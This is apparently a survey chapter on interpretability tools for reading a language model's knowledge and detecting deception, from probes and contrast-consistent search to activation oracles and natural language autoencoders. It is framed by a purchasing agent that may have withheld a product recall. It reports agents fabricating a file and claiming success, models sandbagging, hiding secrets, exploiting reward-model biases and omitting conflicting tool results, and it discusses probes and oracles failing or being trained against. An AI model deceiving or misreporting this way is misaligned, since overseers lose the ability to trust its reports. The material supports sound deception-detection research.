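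*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a larger advantage for probes over simple text features. On logic questions where the model hadn't stated an answer within its first 48 tokens (words or parts of words), a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the text features. But across questions, a language model fine-tuned to read the visible text did better than the probe.

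### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe that is powerful enough may learn to solve a task from its training labels, even if the activations say little about it. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts whether each word in a sentence is a noun, a verb or another part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence, so "valve" might always count as a verb. The labels follow no linguistic rule, so the probe can only do well by memorising them. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

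$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small multi-layer networks that were about as accurate, which is one reason to prefer simple probes. On a task with two possible labels, *Refit the Probe* (2026) found that probes trained on the real labels were right almost 100% of the time, while probes trained on shuffled labels were right between 49.8% and 50.2% of the time.

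The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored about 94.3% on the real task and 74.5% on a control task that gives each word a random label. This suggests poor selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe alone. Activations usually identify the current word, which is enough to look up its random label.

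Control tasks also can't show whether a probe has picked up a property that coincides with the intended one. If the notices that covered the part on order happened to sound more urgent than the others, the recall probe could pass with a perfect score and still be detecting urgent language.

### Truth and its look-alikes

This problem is severe when probing for truth, because people can only label statements whose truth is settled. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that for such statements, "true", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community" coincide. Adding more labels of the same kind won't separate these properties.

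In 2022, Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They reasoned that truth obeys a logical rule, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and looks for a direction whose probabilities $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ make this quantity small on average:

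$$\left(p_{\text{yes}} - (1 - p_{\text{no}})\right)^2 + \min(p_{\text{yes}}, p_{\text{no}})^2$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to one. The second prevents the probe from always answering 0.5. The two terms total 0.01 if the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 if it gives 0.5 and 0.5.

Properties other than truth can satisfy this rule. For example, the answer to "Do most Westerners believe this?" also tends to switch between yes and no when someone negates a statement. Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that such methods may find whatever feature is most prominent in the text instead of the model's knowledge. The method also doesn't indicate which end of the direction means "true", so researchers choose the end that works better on a few labelled examples. Fabien Roger found that this step alone could make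 some random directions look good.

Probes trained with labels also failed when tested on simple negations. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that the probes Azaria and Mitchell trained in 2023 were impressively accurate on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

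A probe can also detect how plausible a conclusion is, rather than whether the model knows it is valid. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that the smallest model saw only the conclusion, their probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Without the premises, it couldn't have been detecting validity. The gap was much larger for conclusions edited only by swapping the roles in a sentence, which leaves it about as plausible as before. For those, the AUC was 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them.

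### Probing models that give false answers

A probe meant to detect what a model takes to be true may instead detect what the model is about to say, and this is the confusion that matters most for an agent that might hide something. In an honest model the two coincide, so a probe trained on honest answers could follow either one, just as a reporter trained on easy questions about the diamond could be a direct translator or a human simulator. Models seem to encode the two separately. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, probes could predict both whether a mathematics problem was solvable and whether the model would say it was, and the second was easier to predict in every model.

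In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 kinds of question. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob. In the arithmetic task, for example, they learned to accept a sum in Bob's prompts only if its first digit was one too high.

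Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts alone and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, most probes still gave the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUC between untruthful and truthful behaviour. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. The best method reached an AUC of 0.79. A probe that followed Bob's mistakes would get 0.53 and one with full access to the truth would get 0.87, so the best method covered about three quarters of that range.

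In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe works nearly as well as at the best layer. Contrast-Consistent Search recovered 54% of the difference when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained without labels on all questions, which is its intended use. It also failed for one model when the prompts varied in style, while most of the probes trained with labels still worked.

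The results are encouraging, but Mallen and colleagues mostly used a light form of fine-tuning, which may leave a model's original knowledge largely in place. As with the secret-keeping models, that knowledge might be harder to recover if the dishonesty developed over long training.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) adapts the Concealed Information Test from criminal investigation. In that test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the one the suspect recognises. Dingeto's version starts with multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. It subtracts the average activations for each question's wrong options from those for the right one, then averages these differences across the questions to get a single direction. On a new question, the option that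 scores highest along this direction counts as the one the model recognises.

When Dingeto prompted eight models to answer falsely, the method still identified the right option 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, it was right 28% to 40% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Dingeto also built an ordinary probe that was right 98.5% of the time, but it had learned to predict what the model would say. Its accuracy fell to chance on cases where the model's belief and output differed.

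A manager with access to the activations could adapt this to the recall. She could show the model the notice's six-digit reference number among decoys and check whether its activations differ for the real one. Dingeto's questions concern facts learned in training, so she would first have to validate the test on contexts she knows contain a notice. She would also need a saved copy of Tuesday's context. The test would work only if nobody had trained the model to defeat it, which Dingeto acknowledges is possible.

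### From encoded to used

Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is available in the activations, not that the model uses it. To show that it does, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

Dingeto did this by adding his recognition direction to the activations of a wrong option. Gemma 2 9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% when he added random directions of the same size. The direction therefore influences answers, though it usually wasn't strong enough to determine them. Because he added the direction from outside, the experiment also can't show that the model relied on it when it gave its original answer.

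The opposite approach is to remove a direction and see whether performance suffers. *Refit the Probe* argues that removing a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information. A model can encode the same fact along several directions, so a new probe may still find it after the experimenter deletes one.

The direction that predicts best may also not be the one that most affects the model's output. Mallen and colleagues found that difference-in-means directions had far more influence on output than directions from logistic regression.

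Activation patching is a more specific method, in which the experimenter copies activations from one run into another and observes how the output changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an experiment in which activations from a chain of reasoning that ended in a wrong answer could still lead to the right answer.

In the valve case, the investigator could rerun Tuesday's order with activations copied from a run in which the notice covered a different part. If the agent's order or confirmation changes, the link to the recall affected its behavior. If nothing changes, the agent may have ignored the recall or withheld it. To find out which, she would have to repeat the experiment without the instruction to hurry.

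### Does the probe find a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation inside a model belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. Gekhman and colleagues set out to measure knowledge and never claimed that their probe reads beliefs. That claim would require much more under these criteria.

Accuracy means the readings are mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. The probe does reasonably well, since it ranks answers better than any of the external scores. But the questions are obscure, and the models' first answers were right only about a fifth of the time, so when the probe is wrong, it is hard to tell whether it misread the model or the model didn't know.

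Coherence means that the readings are logically consistent and don't depend on wording. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low, and a paraphrase should score about the same as the original. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording per question and no negations, so they didn't test coherence. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" 0.465 and "Volvo" 0.080, although both counted as correct. This gap doesn't affect $K$, which only requires both to score higher than the wrong answers, but it would count against coherence if the two are names for the same thing.

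Uniformity means that the same way of reading the activations should work across subjects. One probe covered marriages, products, record labels and books, which is a good sign, but it had been trained on all four. A stricter test would leave books out of the training data and then test the probe on questions about who wrote them. Herrmann and Levinstein see some evidence against uniformity in general. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth could differ even between ordinary and negated statements about cities.

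The probe provides the least evidence that the model uses the representation when it generates an answer. Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings and didn't intervene on the activations. In the 9% of questions where the model never wrote the right answer, whatever the probe detected wasn't enough to produce it.

Not every knowledge claim needs to meet all four criteria. The claim that the recall influenced the order requires evidence of use, but the claim that the fact was stored in the weights does not. An investigator who applies a probe to a kind of text it wasn't trained on is relying on uniformity, even if no one has tested it.

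### Probes for deception, and agents

Another kind of probe looks for signs that the model is deceiving someone, without trying to read the fact it is hiding. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained such probes on Llama 3.3 70B. The training data came from pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and from role-playing scenarios, according to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026). The tests used more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, in a safety evaluation. The probes did well in several of these settings, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warned that they weren't yet robust enough to be a defence on their own.

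*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression worked best of the methods tested. It also describes probes as attractive for monitoring. In another study, a probe for detecting high-stakes conversations rivalled fine-tuned language models while using up to a million times less computation.

A deception probe would help the manager only indirectly. If the probe responds to the valve confirmation, the agent may be hiding something, but she still has to find out what. If it doesn't respond, the agent may never have opened the notice, or may have overlooked it and written the confirmation in good faith.

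Recent tests show that such probes easily learn features of their training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested it on others, such as science and history. At some layers, the probe transferred perfectly. But the false answers all followed a template, and *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template instead of anything about lying. The test also used only 12 facts per subject.

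Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied probes on Llama 3.1 8B that transferred poorly to three new deception datasets. The directions these probes relied on most seemed to reflect superficial features of their training data. Keeping only a few of the main directions along which the training activations varied brought the probes almost level with ones trained directly on the new data. Choosing those directions is difficult without the new data's labels. Having a language model choose them by looking at example texts closed 78% of the gap for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging.

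Agents are harder still, because a misleading sentence may come many steps after the event it misrepresents. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, with some pressure to mislead the user. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this, while another wrote its own "return label" file, sent it, and reported success.

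A language model then compared each report with the record of the run. It could label an agent as knowing the result of an action only from the next turn onwards, so the labels are based on what the agent had seen by each turn. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict these labels and tested the probes on runs by Google's Gemini models.

The probe detected outright false claims with an AUC of 0.979, but when its threshold was set to flag 1% of innocent turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all of them. The benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 1% rate per turn would flag about 15% of innocent runs of that length, and a 5% rate would flag more than half. The test also included very few cases of an agent leaving something out, which is what the withholding agent does.

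Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a smaller open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than Gemini's. This is a sensible way to build a monitor for agents whose activations are unavailable. The result shows that the transcripts contain signs of deception that a probe on a second model can detect, but it isn't evidence of what Gemini itself had encoded. Testing that would mean probing Gemini's own activations, which requires Google's cooperation.

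## Translating activations into sentences

A probe can detect only what its training examples were labelled for. The probe for the recalled valve would indicate whether the model had linked the notice to the part on order. It wouldn't reveal that the model believed the notice was forged, unless the investigator had thought of that possibility and collected labelled examples of it.

Translating activations into sentences can help when nobody would think of the right question to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that occasionally replied in Russian to a prompt written entirely in English. To find out why, the researchers used a tool that turns activations into English text. The text mentioned Russian even at points before the word "vodka", the prompt's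 most obvious cue, and the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

A language model that translates activations into sentences helps most when an investigator has only a vague idea of what to look for. Its weakness is that it can write a plausible sentence about almost anything.

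### Readers that list words

The simplest readers produce single words. A language model converts its last layer's activations into a score for every token that it could write next. The logit lens applies this final step to an earlier layer and lists the tokens with the highest scores. It assumes that all layers use the same coordinates, and in early layers the lists are often meaningless. The Jacobian lens, from Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects for the difference between layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to an activation vector $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, changes the final layer at that position and later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts:

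$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying an activation vector by $J_\ell$ before the final step gives a list of words that the vector tends to make the model write, now or later. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The lists are still noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and each entry is a single token.

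A sentence could express a connection between the notice and this particular order, while a list containing "recall" and "valve" wouldn't show whether the model had made that connection.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built each oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model it would examine, called the target. An investigator uses it as follows:

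1. Run the target on a text and save its activation vectors from one layer.
2. Give the oracle a prompt with the layer's number, one placeholder for each saved vector, and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved vector to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

Before adding a saved vector $v$, the software rescales it to the length of the oracle's own vector $h$:

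$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

If $h$ is (3, 4), its length is 5, so a saved vector of (0, 20) shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activations but not their size.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracles had to identify the instructions an assistant was following, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, they had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the largest group, they had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or just after the saved activations. The researchers could get all the right answers from ordinary text, so they never trained the oracles on models with secrets.

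The oracles nevertheless recovered some secrets. On the models that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to hide a word, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box tool. For the hidden encoded instruction, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier tool. The 59% score is still far below the 97% that Cywiński and colleagues reached without using activations.

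Success on ordinary text is harder to interpret, because activations carry much of the surrounding text. An oracle could reconstruct that text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people and saved activations only from the words "My name is" and a name. They then asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for a copy without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The oracles must have got some of these facts from the activations, since the facts weren't in the text. But they missed most of them, even though the fine-tuned open models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly when asked directly. Part of the gap may come from these models themselves,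 because their accuracy fell almost to chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found the oracles less useful. The answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and when they pressed an oracle for specifics, it confidently made them up. They attribute many apparent successes to text inversion.

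Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the near-chance results on yes-or-no questions were partly a threshold problem, like the one that made Villuri and colleagues' smallest model always answer YES. On a test for flattery of the user, an oracle was right 50% of the time, but its relative scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUC of 0.83. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on questions about what a model would write later in its reasoning, choosing questions whose answers the text so far didn't give away. This and other changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still frequently invented details.

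### Natural language autoencoders

Oracle training depends on questions whose answers researchers already know. A natural language autoencoder avoids this by translating an activation vector into text and back again, so that the original vector serves as the answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two modified copies of the target. The *verbalizer* receives one activation vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* receives only this description and has to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the vector $h$ and its reconstruction, where $V$ is the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor:

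$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each vector, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to better reconstructions.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$:

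$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

If guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the reconstructions give 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

An unmodified copy of the target writes nonsense when it receives an activation vector in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries. They cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what information a language model would need to predict the next words. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This initial training gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

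The loss doesn't require the description to be true, or even in English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The summaries, and a penalty for drifting too far from their style, keep the text readable. The two copies might still develop a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words carries most of the information.

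### The tool that returned 492

In one test, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem and asked it to use a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different answer. The instructions described the tool's outputs as hidden from the user, but also required the model to report results accurately.

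The model may have overlooked the tool's result, or it may have noticed the conflict and not reported it. The purchasing agent's manager faces the same uncertainty when a confirmation omits a recall.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at many points in the transcript. These suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later went back to that answer instead of using the tool's result. The descriptions referred to deception and to something being incorrect only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

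They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much a model's individual features contribute to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" became active at the tool's result. Both contributed to the final answer, but the 91 feature contributed more.

This is good evidence that the model had read and encoded the tool's result, and that its own earlier calculation outweighed that result. The graph explains why the model wrote 491 but not why it left out the disagreement, so the explanation involving deception depends on the descriptions alone.

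### Editing a planned rhyme

An autoencoder also makes a simpler causal test possible, because its reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before it had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. They then carried out three steps:

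1. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
2. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and subtracted one vector from the other to get a difference $\Delta$.
3. They added this difference to the model's activations at the line break, with a strength $\alpha$:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

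When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The change worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activations outright with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The experiment proves that changing the activations at the line break can change the end of the next line. It is weaker evidence that the original description was right, because adding a "mouse" vector anywhere might make the model write about mice, whether or not it was planning a rhyme.

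A second experiment partly deals with this. The instructions revealed a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They regard this as evidence that the descriptions had captured what the model believed about the reward, because the edit didn't simply promote a word that appeared in the answer.

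Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker interpretation that explains the result equally well. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if its prompt had stated that even numbers are penalised. In that case the activations influence the choice, but they could represent a belief, the task's instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt and didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

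A useful control would be to add the same difference at places where the description mentions neither rabbits nor rewards. If the edit worked equally well there, its success would be weak evidence that the description was accurate.

### Invented details

Many claims in the descriptions are false, and anyone can check some of them against the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a description from the rhyme example quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Another description, of a passage about Korean royal records, named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

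Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions were right more often about a text's general theme than about names or quotations. They also compared descriptions across the last ten tokens of a text, and claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

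Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, traces the problem to the loss, which never rewards a description for ruling out a similar but false one. Denamganaï tested a released autoencoder by having its reconstructor turn two descriptions into vectors and checking which vector was closer to the original activation. The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons with descriptions from other conversations, but only 60.2% of comparisons with a copy in which one claim had been made false. The second result is hard to distinguish from chance, with 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points. The test may be slightly unfair because it treats the original description as true. If the verbalizer had invented the claim that was altered, neither version should have won.

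In the valve case, a manager might trust repeated references to a product recall, but she shouldn't trust a six-digit reference number in a description unless she can match it to the notice.

Oracles are also more reliable when their sampled answers agree. In a hidden-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, and 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten sampled answers agreed. Only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

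Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training that used a language model to reward claims that matched the text and penalise those that didn't. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. More ordinary training didn't reliably help either. Results on all their tests improved in the first 100 rounds, but some later got worse even though the reconstructions kept improving.

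### Confidence and blind spots

An oracle's own statement of confidence is nearly worthless. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran 6,000 hidden-word tests on each of four oracles. They compared five measures of confidence. Two were the probability the oracle gave to the answer it wrote, and its scores for five labels from "very low" to "very high". The table covers the other three: a number that the oracle stated, the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed, and the probability it gave its choice when it had to pick from a list of 20 words. The AUCs show how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones:

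| Target model | Correct, free answer | AUC, stated confidence | AUC, agreement of 20 samples | Correct, choosing from the list | AUC, choosing from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 65% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 53% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 59% | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 55% | 0.96 |

The oracle for Gemma-2-9B gave its confidence as 100 almost every time. A list of candidate answers helped because nearly all the wrong answers given without it were words such as "secret" or "password", which weren't on the list. An investigator who can list the possible answers should have the oracle score each one. Someone looking for an unknown motive has no list and has to rely on agreement between samples or on the probability of the written answer.

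An oracle can also learn not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on activations from models that were hiding a word. Training an oracle on the model that hides "leaf" made it worse at finding "leaf". For models that gave hints and had trained only on the game, an oracle based on the original model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%.

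The failing oracles' activations still contained the information, since a probe on them could identify the hidden word far more often than chance. Undoing the fine-tuning in some of the oracles' middle layers made the right word more likely again. The oracles probably learned to ignore the word because it was in the background of every training example and so never helped them tell one answer from another.

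This matters because an auditor may not have a clean earlier version of a suspect model to build a reader from. The 94% also shouldn't be taken as typical, because the models in that comparison had no ordinary conversations in their fine-tuning data. Karvonen and colleagues cite a finding by Minder and colleagues that such narrow training leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations.

### The target's knowledge or the reader's inference?

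Suppose a description of the purchasing agent's activations reads "the valve on order is under recall". The model may have connected the recall notice to the order itself, or its activations may have contained only the notice and the order, and the reader that produced the description connected them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbalizer could in principle make inferences that go beyond the activations. They suspect this is less of a problem than with asking the model a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives a single vector instead of the whole context. That limits which facts it can combine, but one vector can carry many facts, and the verbalizer is a capable language model with its own knowledge.

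Anthropic's auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed supposed biases in the systems that score models during training. The model had learned to exploit these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with an autoencoder discovered the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for auditors without one. None of these auditors could search the training data. But the autoencoder started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights also contained information about the invented study. When a description of the chocolate recipe mentioned known biases, that idea may have come from the target's activations or from the verbalizer's own weights.

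The difference hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has *stored*, since the verbalizer got its memory from the target, but it matters a great deal for a claim about what the model had *encoded* while writing the recipe. The best evidence for that claim is that autoencoders trained on a later layer often mentioned specific scoring biases but did not produce terms for the general idea. A verbalizer working purely from memory should have been able to produce the general terms at either layer.

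Several controls can help to separate the two sources:

- **Changing the activations.** If the description stays the same when the activations come from a different run, it doesn't depend on the target's state. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) applies this check by keeping a fixed set of candidate phrases and swapping the activations. In Torrielli and colleagues' test, an oracle without activations could name the right word at most one time in 20.
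- **Subtracting a model without the secret.** Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, described the difference between the activations of a secret-keeping model and its original version. This recovered the hidden word for most of the models.
- **Separating reading from answering.** In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) have one model reconstruct text from an activation vector and a second, unmodified model answer questions from that text. An investigator can read the text in between and see what the answer was based on.
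- **Giving another model only the text.** If it produces the same account without any activations, the account isn't evidence of anything hidden.

Bazzani and Mossing used the last of these controls. They asked Qwen3-8B for a blog author's age group, the period of a book, or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, the model did better with descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. An ordinary copy of Qwen therefore couldn't have produced these descriptions simply by reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the strength of the control depends on the comparison model. The control also can't rule out that training had made the verbalizer better at drawing such inferences.

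None of these controls shows that the target used the information. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and their improvements to the autoencoder didn't help. They cite a comparison in which several methods of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

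For the valve, the manager could generate descriptions of the agent's activations around the point where it placed the order, then repeat this with a notice about a different part. If the descriptions repeatedly mentioned a recall affecting this order only with the original notice, the activations must have carried information that distinguished the two cases. That information might be only the part numbers, which the model generating the descriptions could have matched itself. She would still need activation patching to test whether the agent had made the match and used it.

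## Inspecting an agent's memory and files

Activation patching requires the model's weights, which the manager of a purchasing agent rarely has. But she can usually open the agent's files, because many agents keep their notes and a transcript of their work on the owner's computer. The files may show whether the agent opened the recall notice, wrote it down, or reread the note before ordering the valve.

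### What an agent writes down and when it reads it back

Agents differ in what they keep outside the model. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview of current systems, describes how Claude Code and OpenClaw use files, Mem0 and LangMem extract facts from conversations, and LangGraph saves checkpoints of each conversation and keeps a separate store that all conversations share.

OpenClaw is fairly easy to inspect because its memory consists of plain text files. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes a file of curated long-term notes, `MEMORY.md`, and a file about the user, `USER.md`. The software loads both when a session starts. The agent also keeps a file of notes for each day. The software loads today's and yesterday's notes in a new session, and the agent can search older ones by meaning or by exact terms such as a part number.

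A line in one of these files doesn't always reach the model. If `MEMORY.md` grows too long, OpenClaw keeps the whole file on disk but loads a shortened copy. The files also change when nobody is using the agent, because a scheduled process called dreaming moves material from the daily notes into `MEMORY.md` and can merge or replace entries there. If the manager finds a line about the recall in that file on Friday, dreaming may have put it there on Wednesday night.

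### What summaries leave out

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, the model receives only a summary of its earlier context. Anything the summary omits is gone for the rest of the session unless the agent reads it again from a file or tool. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90% to 99% of the tokens and that the model may keep different things each time.

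The model that writes the summary has to predict what will matter later. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the OpenAI Codex tool's instruction to include progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and "critical data". On Monday nobody had asked for a valve, so the recall notice might not have looked critical. Even a summary that mentions the notice may omit the part number, since summaries tend to drop specific values and exceptions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026).

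Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured such losses with recent commercial models. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without copying the original, going online or wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. Task scores mostly held up, because the agents could reread their work from disk, while the rules existed only in the context. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build, and "Don't buy this valve" is closer to the first kind.

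Before compaction, OpenClaw gives the agent an extra turn to save important information to its notes. The full conversation also stays on disk, according to OpenClaw. But the summarizer receives only the beginning and end of a long tool result, usually 2,000 characters in total. If the part number was in the middle of a long notice, the summarizer would not receive it. An investigator would still find the number in the transcript, and might wrongly conclude that the agent still had it on Tuesday.

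### Comparing disk images

Gruber and Hilgert wanted to know what an investigator could recover from a computer running the AI assistant OpenClaw. They installed version 2026.2.2-3, from February 2026, on a Debian Linux virtual machine, and first read the source code to see where the software might store data. Then, one action at a time, they set up the assistant, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events, and had it start subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task).

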